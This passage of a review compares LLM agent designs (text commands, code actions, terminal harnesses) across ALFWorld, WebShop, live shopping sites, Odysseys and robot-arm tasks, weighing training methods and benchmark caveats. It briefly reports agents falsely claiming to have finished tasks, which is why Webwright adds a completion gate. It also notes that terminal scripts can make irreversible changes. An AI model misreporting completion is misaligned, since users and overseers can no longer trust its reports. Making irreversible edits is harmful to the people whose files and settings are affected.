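| ALFWorld | Model calls | 27,607 | 5,049 | 6,385 |
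| | Tokens | 19.0 million | 9.6 million | 5.0 million |
| | Average reward | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld | Model calls | 12,833 | 5,984 | 3,500 |
| | Tokens | 15.4 million | 15.2 million | 4.0 million |
| | Average reward | 100 | 60.8 | 88.5 |
| WebShop | Model calls | 7,181 | 3,853 | 2,473 |
| | Tokens | 9.4 million | 9.2 million | 2.7 million |
| | Average reward | 82.3 | 94.6 | 97.5 |

The filter keeps the best 40% of each format's runs, so the quality of the training data depends on how well DeepSeek handled that format. DeepSeek handled CodeAct badly on ScienceWorld, so the CodeAct model learned partly from experiments that DeepSeek had not finished. CodeAct trails ReAct by 12 points in the average, and ScienceWorld accounts for about 9 of them. The average counts ScienceWorld and ALFWorld twice and WebShop once.

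Data quality can't explain the WebShop result, because ReAct had the worst training data there and still scored nine points above CodeAct. The runs kept for training may also cover different tasks for each format, since DeepSeek could solve a task in one format and fail it in another. Training only on tasks that DeepSeek solved in all three formats would have made a cleaner test.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the ScienceWorld training for ReAct and ReCode with stricter filters. When they kept only the best 10% of runs, ReCode scored 44.9 on the seen tasks and ReAct scored 34.1. At 20% the scores were 55.3 and 36.3, and at 30% they were 57.6 and 47.5. At 40%, ReAct caught up, scoring 60.3 to ReCode's 59.9. ReCode learned more from a small number of runs, but it gained only about 2 points in each of the last two steps. ReAct gained 13 points in the last step and might have moved ahead with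 more data.

ReCode's efficiency looks greater when measured per token. Its full training set of 3,500 model calls contains about as much text as ReAct's smallest set of 3,094 calls, but ReCode scored 59.9 and ReAct scored 34.1. ReCode runs are short, so the same amount of training text covers about four times as many laboratory tasks.

These results all come from imitating DeepSeek, which itself scored only 22.9 on WebShop as a ReAct agent. Two text agents from other groups, both trained on Llama-3-8B, scored 64.6 and 66.6 on WebShop, well above the fine-tuned ReCode agent's 50.9, though they won only about 65% of the unseen ALFWorld games. Yu and colleagues copied those figures from an earlier paper, so the set-ups differ. Still, the figures suggest that a model can learn to do better on WebShop than it would by copying DeepSeek.

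### Reinforcement learning with one text command per turn

In reinforcement learning, the model practises the tasks itself and learns from its own rewards. Most of the 2025 and 2026 work of this kind on ALFWorld and WebShop trains agents that choose one text command per turn. A common starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt:

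$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The update makes every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed attempt about −0.6.

GRPO gives every command in an attempt the same credit. It rewards a pointless trip to a drawer if the agent wins the game anyway, and it penalises a good search if the agent puts the apple in the wrong place at the end. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them.

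*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) estimates credit for each command separately, without playing extra games. After a game ends, the method computes how likely the model was to issue each of its commands, first with the original prompt and then with a prompt that gives the game's final observation as the goal. If the game ended with a cooled potato, for example, the second prompt should make a trip to the fridge more likely and a detour to a drawer less likely. The ratio of the two likelihoods, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, scales the command's reward. The method then compares this scaled reward with those of commands issued from the same situation in other attempts, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

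*DEPTH BEFORE BREADTH* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the tasks easier at first by starting the agent a few commands before the end of a successful run. The starting point moves back each time the agent succeeds reliably. The method also divides each attempt into an opening and a finish. The agent tries two finishes from every situation that the openings reach, and each opening earns credit according to how often its finishes succeed. This requires successful runs to start from and a simulator that can restart in the middle of a task, since a real shop would not allow such restarts.

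The table compares success rates for both methods, plain GRPO and an untrained ReAct agent, on two sizes of Qwen2.5. All agents had the usual step limits.

| Agent | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ReAct | 12.8% | 31.2% | 11.3% | 19.5% |
| GRPO, as Du and colleagues list it | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GRPO, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi list it | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
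| Du and colleagues' method | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| RELACE | 96.4% | 97.7% | 79.4% | 82.3% |

A text agent with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96% on ALFWorld, about the same as the fine-tuned ReCode agent with 7 billion. The 7B text agents also won 92% and 100% of the pick-two games, where a code agent's stored variables should help most. The training took little computing by current standards. In a timing run on WebShop with eight H100 graphics processors, each RELACE update took 86 seconds, so 200 updates with the smaller model take just under five hours.

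Part of the gain over untrained agents comes from the weak prompts those agents were given. As an untrained ReAct agent, Qwen2.5-7B won 31% of ALFWorld games in this table but 63% in tests by Yu and colleagues. The two papers also took their GRPO figures from different earlier work. For the 1.5B model on WebShop, those figures differ by 15 points, nearly twice RELACE's lead over the higher one. Small differences between training methods are therefore weak evidence that one method is better, but the jump from untrained to trained agents is far too large to come from such details. Du and colleagues tested a single trained checkpoint with three random seeds, so their error bars don't show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again.

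Chakrabarti and Indurthi's prompts also make the agent's choice easier. They contain the task, the model's most recent commands and the replies, and a list of every command the environment will accept at that moment. The model writes some reasoning and picks from the list, so it can't get stuck repeating a misspelt command. A code agent couldn't use such a list in the same way, since it writes several commands at once.

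The WebShop scores are well above the 59.6% that expert human shoppers scored in the original study, and the wording of the instructions may be one reason. In the purchase that Chakrabarti and Indurthi print, the request is for a shirt with "color: heather grey, fit type: youth, size: medium". The trained agent pasted most of the request into the search box, opened the first result, clicked the three options and bought the shirt, in six actions. If this example is typical, the agent has less to judge than one given paraphrases such as "puffy soles".

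GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, succeeded on only 25% of the same benchmark without training, even at a high reasoning setting. The 1.5-billion-parameter model more likely learned what earns rewards in this particular shop, such as choosing every option the request names and buying before the limit, than how to understand shoppers better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

Neither paper trains a code agent, so they can't show whether code would still help after this much practice. On ALFWorld, code could do little except reduce the number of model calls, and the reduction would be modest if the trained agents' games are short. The printed ALFWorld game, in which the agent has to put a cooled potato on the dining table, also took six commands.

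### Practising in a Python interpreter

Code agents also improve with practice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to act in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. The agent writes Python in a persistent interpreter and reaches the apps through 457 functions. It trained on 72 tasks, made up of three versions each of only 24 scenarios. The reward was the share of a task's automatic tests that the agent passed.

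| Agent | Normal test tasks | Harder test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 61.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained with GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained with LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

LOOP, the researchers' own method, resembles GRPO but reuses each batch of attempts for several updates and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Adding the division lowered the score on the normal tasks from 71.3% to 61.9%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the division gives too much weight to tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and that the model could learn more from tasks it solves sometimes.

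They also fine-tuned the model on AppWorld's own solution programs, and its success rate on the normal tasks fell sharply to 6.2%. This may be because finished solutions include little of the looking up and correcting that an agent has to do when it doesn't know the answer.

Before training, the model often submitted several blocks of code in one turn, assuming each would work (a kind of blind batch). After training, it did so about a sixth as often, though the total amount of code it wrote barely changed. It also read the documentation of the apps' functions 1.6 times as often, and its use of words such as "assuming" in its reasoning fell from 0.68 to 0.02 per task.

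In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about unpaid requests. The untrained model guessed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained one looked them up in the phone's contacts first. BlackSwan's checks also make the agent look things up before acting, but through prompts instead of training.

Chen and colleagues didn't train a text agent on the same tasks, so their study shows that a code agent gains from practice but not whether it gains more than a text agent would. A newer model can also make up the gain without training. The plain, untrained agent in the BlackSwan study ran on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model, and completed 48.0% of AppWorld's harder tasks, about as many as Chen and colleagues' trained agent.

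### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

The most direct comparison of how designs respond to reinforcement learning comes from a different kind of task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on short versions of six tasks about long texts and then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They did this with four designs:

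- The model alone, with the whole text in its prompt.
- Pi, a terminal agent that searches a file with shell commands and can send questions to helper agents.
- CodeAct, with the text stored in a variable and no sub-calls.
- The recursive harness from *Recursive Language Models*, which adds sub-calls to this.

Each cell in the table gives a design's score on the long versions of the tasks, before and after training on a mixture of all six short versions. A perfect score is 1.

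| Task (length compared with training) | Model alone | Terminal agent | CodeAct | Recursive harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2, finding passages (64×) | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks, following links in a graph (2–8×) | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench Pro, mixed questions (8×) | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
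| OOLONG, labelling every line (8×) | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, comparing entries (4×) | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval, choosing the best answer (16×) | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The model alone gained almost nothing on the long versions, although it often learned the short ones faster than the code agents did. CodeAct gained a great deal on MRCRv2 and GraphWalks, which a program can solve. On GraphWalks, the program follows links through a list, and the same few lines of code work however long the list is. On OOLONG, the agent has to judge what kind of question is on each line, and the trained CodeAct agent scored zero. The recursive harness improved on all six tasks because it can send those judgements to sub-calls.

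Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a good harness keeps each model call "locally in-distribution", meaning that each prompt is of a kind the model can already handle, even if the whole task is longer than anything in training. In one OOLONG training run, the text had 787 questions. The agent's program split them into groups of 20 and sent each group to a sub-call for labelling, making 41 sub-calls in all. In a test run with 6,374 questions, the main model wrote nearly the same program, which made 321 sub-calls, each again labelling only a small group. The model alone had to read a text eight times longer than any it had trained on.

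One test of the explanation measured how closely the agents' long runs resembled runs from training. The designs that kept the text out of the prompt reused their earlier behaviour more, but reuse didn't guarantee a correct answer. On one OOLONG task, the terminal agent asked a helper to count the lines with each of two labels, and the helper returned 12 and 1. On a file eight times as long, the agent sent the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was right for the short file but wrong for the long one.

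The account is a little circular. Zhang and colleagues count a sub-task as in-distribution if the model solves it reliably, whether or not anything similar appeared in training, so saying that an agent succeeds when its sub-tasks are in-distribution is close to saying that it succeeds when it can solve them. The claim that the main model's plan carries over to longer inputs is less obvious, and the experiment supports it well.

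CodeAct and the recursive harness differ in more than the sub-calls. Printed output was cut off at 20,000 characters for the recursive agent, but CodeAct could print without limit, including the whole text, so some of its failures may come from an overfull prompt. Most of the long tests have only 20 to 50 questions, and Zhang and Khattab also designed the recursive harness.

Training on short tasks also helped less on harder benchmarks that did not share the training tasks' structure. Averaged over eight of these, it raised the recursive agent's score from 15.3 to 22.3 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, no better than the untrained model alone (22.6). With the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, the recursive agent scored 46.1 before training, compared with 30.5 for the model alone, and training added only 2.4 points.

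More targeted training did better. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 work out a suitable program for each benchmark and invent easier tasks that the same program would solve. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B mostly on runs that followed those programs, and its average rose to 58.5. The share of runs with at least one sub-call rose from 43% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from 18.4 to 6.5. The model mainly learned a strategy for dividing the work, much like the one that REPL-Plan's solved examples supply for WebShop.

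Searching a house resembles GraphWalks and comparing many products resembles OOLONG, so the results fit the expectation that a plain interpreter is enough for ALFWorld while WebShop needs sub-calls. The trained text agents did well on both benchmarks without an interpreter or sub-calls, but they were tested on the same kinds of task they had practised, under the same step limits. They never faced tasks many times longer than those in training, and the designs in this experiment differed most on such tasks. A fair trial would train a text agent and a code agent on kitchens with ten receptacles and test both in a house with a hundred.

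## Tests on live websites and simulated robots

WebShop pages have at most about 500 tokens, while the real online shop pages that Liu and colleagues used in a further test of REPL-Plan had 4,000 to 20,000. If an agent compared ten products on such a site, at 10,000 tokens per page, a text-only loop that kept every page in its prompt would process about 2.1 million input tokens. Its last prompt would be too long for GPT-4o mini, the model used in this test. A program that sent each product page to a sub-call would process about 106,000 input tokens. A text agent that kept only the current page would process about 240,000, but it would have to remember which products it had already checked.

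### REPL-Plan in five online shops

Liu and colleagues gave the agents each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that browsers build for screen readers. Every link and button has a number, which the agent uses in commands such as `click [11]`. Before each model call, they also cut page text that the agent didn't need.

The agents shopped at Best Buy, Dell, Staples, Zappos and Nordstrom. At each shop, a simple task was to add any one item of a given kind, such as a laptop, to the cart, which takes about five actions. A complex task was to go through the search results and add every item that met a condition, such as printers that print at least 12 pages per minute or Swiss-made watches. A researcher did the tasks by hand, and the table gives each agent's score as a share of that person's score, averaged over three attempts per task.

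| Tasks | REPL-Plan | ReAct | THREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86.7% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Complex | 39.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

If each attempt at a simple task counts as either a success or a failure, ReAct and REPL-Plan each succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts. Long pages alone therefore didn't prevent a text agent from succeeding, and code gave no advantage when the task had no repeated steps.

Liu and colleagues traced one complex task to show how the two agents came apart. GPT-4o mini made a mistake in both runs. As the ReAct agent, it lost its place in the list, went back to a product it had already checked and kept repeating the same steps until the run ended. As the REPL-Plan agent, it made up the number of a link and clicked the wrong element. But the program's main loop held the list of products, much like this:

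```python
for link in product_links:
    act("click [" + link + "]")
    if item_matches(description):
        add_to_cart()
    go_back()
```

The wrong click affected one pass through the loop, and the program then moved on to the next product. This is direct evidence that loops help an agent keep its place, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The loop doesn't detect the mistake, so the agent may still miss a product it should have bought, and REPL-Plan's 39.6% suggests that it missed many.

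REPL-Plan's 22-point lead on the complex tasks comes from only five tasks, so a much better result on one shop could account for most of it. Liu and colleagues chose the tasks themselves, and the solved example in the prompt was a Best Buy task of the same kind, adding phones rated at least 4.5. THREAD's scores are weak evidence about splitting tasks in text, because THREAD had already got stuck in endless loops on WebShop when it used GPT-4o mini, and several attempts to fix this did not make it work on long pages.

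### Webwright's terminal

The REPL-Plan agent still worked through one browser page at a time. *Webwright*, a May 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, instead gave the model a terminal, in a harness of about 1,000 lines. Each model call produces a shell command, which often runs a script that controls a browser through the Playwright library. One script can open a browser, fill in a form, loop over search results, print what it finds and close the browser.

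The agent's lasting memory is a folder of scripts, logs and screenshots, whereas REPL-Plan stores information in an interpreter's variables. The harness condenses the history into a summary every 20 steps to keep the prompt short. It also has a completion gate, because the model often claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Before the agent can stop, it must run a final script in a fresh folder, with logs and screenshots, and then judge the result a success. Otherwise, the run continues.

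Lu and colleagues tested Webwright on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, where a language model judges each run. With a limit of 100 steps, GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 84.7%. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.3 steps and $2.37 per task. Opus 4.7 averaged only 21.9 steps but cost $6.09 per task because its token prices are higher. The models completed about 82% of the tasks within 50 steps, and the next 50 added three or four points.

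The second benchmark, *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), has longer tasks. Its 200 tasks run across several live sites, and their instructions average 272 words. The researchers wrote 30 of the tasks themselves and had a model write 90 by combining people's real browsing histories and 80 from human-written examples. One task asks for a spreadsheet of ten New York knee surgeons, with each surgeon's profile page left open in its own tab. A model checks each run against a list of about six requirements, and the main score is the share of tasks on which the agent meets all of them.

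In October 2026 the same Microsoft group published a successor, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which extends the terminal design to desktop programs. The table combines the Webwright results with those reported in *CUAWright*. The clicking agent looks at screenshots and predicts the screen coordinates to click.

| Agent | Model | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 33.5% |
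| Webwright | GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 60.1% |
| CUAWright | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| CUAWright | GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 88.0% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the terminal agents using GPT-5.4 lead by 3.3 and 4.7 points, each less than twice its standard error. The Webwright report describes large gains at every level of difficulty, but over a weaker clicking agent that its authors ran themselves. Webwright and the clicking agent in the table both completed 76.6% of the hard tasks.

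The gains on Odysseys are much larger, but Webwright's score of 60.1% is puzzling. If each of the 200 tasks was run once, the share completed must be a multiple of half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues may have left out a few tasks or run some more than once. They may instead have reported the average share of requirements met, on which the clicking agent scored 55.4% rather than 33.5%. The CUAWright figures don't have this problem, since 77.5% is exactly 155 tasks, and they also show where the gain arose.

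| Odysseys tasks | Number | Clicking, GPT-5.4 | CUAWright, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Medium | 46 | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard | 109 | 3.7% | 69.7% |

Many hard tasks involve repetition. One is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport and accommodation for each. On tasks like this, with 10 to 30 places to look up, the clicking agents often got stuck collecting the first kind of information and scored zero. ReAct had a similar problem in the shops, where it lost its place in a list of products.

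### What the terminal adds to clicking

Clicking agents on Odysseys could already do some of what distinguishes code from text commands. GPT-5.4 wrote its clicks and keystrokes in Python and sent an average of 2.03 actions per call, with a maximum of 24. In eight runs it put a whole table into a Python string and pasted it into a spreadsheet all at once. In 23 runs, when a product page failed to load properly, it read details such as sizes and stock status from the page's source.

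Python and batching therefore can't explain the gain by themselves. Fewer calls can't explain it either, because Webwright averaged 76.1 steps on Odysseys and the clicking agent averaged 64.4. The CUAWright paper also gives 76.1 for its own agent, which scored 17 points higher, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. A more likely explanation for the gain is that a script can read a page's contents directly, loop over them and save the results in a file, while the clicking agent mostly reads screenshots.

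Lu and colleagues tested how much files help GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks. The agent completed 15.5% of the tasks when the prompt told it not to create or change files from the terminal, compared with 27.6% without that instruction. The restriction also forced the agent to edit documents through the programs' windows, so the drop doesn't measure only the loss of files as memory.

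The completion gate might also have helped Webwright. On four of the seven Odysseys tasks where the clicking GPT-5.4 agent scored zero, its run ended with a detailed plan and then an empty action, which the gate would probably have rejected. But seven tasks are too few to explain a 27-point gain, and the results for CUAWright suggest that current models often check their work unprompted. Adding a separate planner and a separate verifier left CUAWright's OSWorld scores about the same or slightly lower, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the median run grew from 101 turns to 151.

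Unlike the web tests, the desktop tests also compare costs. With GPT-5.5, the terminal agent cost $10.10 per task and completed 25.7% of tasks, while the standard clicking agent cost $16.10 and completed 13.9%. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, using the terminal agent instead of the clicking agent lowered the cost from $13.90 to $4.40 per task, but the completion rate barely changed (27.3% to 27.6%). A price cut accounted for $1.30 of the drop in cost.

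These comparisons are not independent, because Lawrence Jang, who led the work on *Odysseys*, and three of the people who created Online-Mind2Web also co-wrote the CUAWright paper. The judges also receive different evidence from the two kinds of agent. For Online-Mind2Web, the terminal agent was told to save screenshots at important points, so it partly chose what the judge received. Jang and colleagues compared the Odysseys judge's decisions with people's on 120 runs and found that they agreed about 93% of the time, but all of those runs came from a clicking agent.

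*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent comparison, although it shares an author, Huan Sun, with the CUAWright paper. It has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications modelled on services such as Slack and Airbnb. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ReAct agent completed 30.3% of the tasks and OpenCode, a coding agent, completed 48.0%. The two agents had different tools for audio and video, but the gap was no smaller on the 221 tasks that involved neither audio nor video (26.2% against 47.5%).

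OpenCode, however, had a ready-made set of browser tools, so it didn't need to write its own browser scripts. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using a coding agent's harness on web tasks than for code actions. Kerboua and colleagues warn against crediting the harness alone, because agents limited to 50 steps can still differ in how many tokens they use and how often they look at the page.

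*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) isolates the effect of the interface better by comparing three agents that use the same model on the same business tasks. One clicks through a browser, one calls a curated set of tools, and one writes code in a terminal to call the software's programming interface directly. Lu and colleagues cite it as showing that the terminal agent can beat the other two. But it covers only software with a programming interface, and an ordinary shopper at an online store usually doesn't have access to one.

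### When pages change or need looking at

A Webwright run can produce a program that takes arguments, so someone can reuse it with a different date or destination. This spreads the $2.37 cost over later tasks. Lu and colleagues report that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could choose the right program and complete tasks on sites with more than five saved programs.

They didn't test how long such a program keeps working, and they list stale scripts and silent failures as the main drawbacks of the approach. If a shop renames its "Add to cart" button "Add to bag", a script that looks for the old label stops with an error, and the agent can repair it. If the shop instead changes how it sorts its results, a script that buys the first one will buy the wrong product without raising an error. In the desktop tests, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote 776 scripts and reused only a quarter of them, even within a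 single task.

Changes to the sites also make scores hard to compare, because an agent tested in October may face different pages from one tested in April. Kerboua and colleagues avoid this by resetting every application to the same state before each task. Their method can't test how an agent copes with a redesign, though, since the pages never change.

Some tasks also need an agent to look at the screen. In the desktop tests, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent attempted 30 of the 105 tasks without simulating the mouse or keyboard, and used simulated input at least once on the other 75, for example to drag puzzle pieces. It completed 33% of the tasks it attempted without simulated input and 25% of the others. With so few tasks, the gap could be chance, and because the agent chose its own method, the tasks where it used simulated input may have been harder.

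The limit of reading a page as text is clearer with video. One task in *WebArena-Pro* is to determine whether a video about electronic components shows any soldering. The transcript doesn't mention it. A Qwen3.6-27B agent answered correctly only after it extracted ten frames and saw a soldering iron in two of them. Of 43 tasks that depend on audio or video content, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 completed 14.0% without media tools and 48.8% with them. A program can extract the frames, but the model still has to look at them, much as REPL-Plan's sub-calls have to judge a product page.

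Scripts can also do more damage than clicks. Lu and colleagues warn that an agent that edits files and settings directly may make changes it can't undo, and they leave safeguards such as automatic rollback to future work.

### Two tasks for a robot arm

Programs have a different advantage in robot control, because the agent has to choose numbers as well as commands. Yu and colleagues tested ReCode on two tasks in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. In PickCube, a robot arm must grasp a cube and carry it to a target position, and in PullCube it must pull the cube to a target. The agent can move the hand a chosen distance in each of three directions, rotate it, and open or close the gripper by any amount. After each command, it receives the positions of the hand, cube and target as text.

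The simulator limits how far one command can move the hand. If the limit were 5 centimetres and the cube were 40 centimetres away, the agent would need at least eight moves. A text-only loop would make a model call for each, and every call would have to subtract one set of decimal coordinates from another. A program can do the whole approach in a few lines:

```python
while distance(hand, cube) > 0.005:
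    dx = cube[0] - hand[0]
    dy = cube[1] - hand[1]
    dz = cube[2] - hand[2]
    hand = read_position(act(f"move({dx}, {dy}, {dz})"))
```

The interpreter does the arithmetic exactly. The loop also corrects itself by measuring the remaining distance after every move, so the model doesn't need the limit in advance.

Yu and colleagues compared ReCode with ReAct and with Code-as-Policies, a 2023 robotics method by Liang and colleagues. In Code-as-Policies, the model writes a program for the whole task and fills in any missing functions before the robot moves. ReCode writes the code for later parts after it gets the results of earlier ones. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts per task.

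| Model | Agent | PickCube | PullCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | ReAct | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code-as-Policies | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | ReCode | 78% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Code-as-Policies | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReCode | 90% | 100% |

ReCode and Code-as-Policies, which both write programs, beat ReAct with both models, although the 14-point gap between Code-as-Policies and ReAct on PullCube with Gemini could be chance. ReCode's lead over Code-as-Policies is large on PickCube with GPT-4o mini and on PullCube with Gemini. Its other two leads, of 12 and 8 points, are close to one standard error. Yu and colleagues attribute ReCode's lead to Code-as-Policies writing static programs, which can't adapt once the arm starts moving. That explanation fits when each method writes its code, but they set up both agents themselves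 and did not test a version of ReCode that wrote all its code first.

The simulator also removes a hard part of robotics by reporting exact positions. A robot with a camera has to estimate where the cube is, and a loop that relies on a bad estimate will steer to the wrong place. When agents had to work from images in the simulated household EB-Habitat, blind batches lowered their scores by about ten points, a larger drop than in ALFWorld. Two tasks with one cube can't show whether ReCode's advantage would remain despite such errors, or how it would do with objects that slip or block each other.
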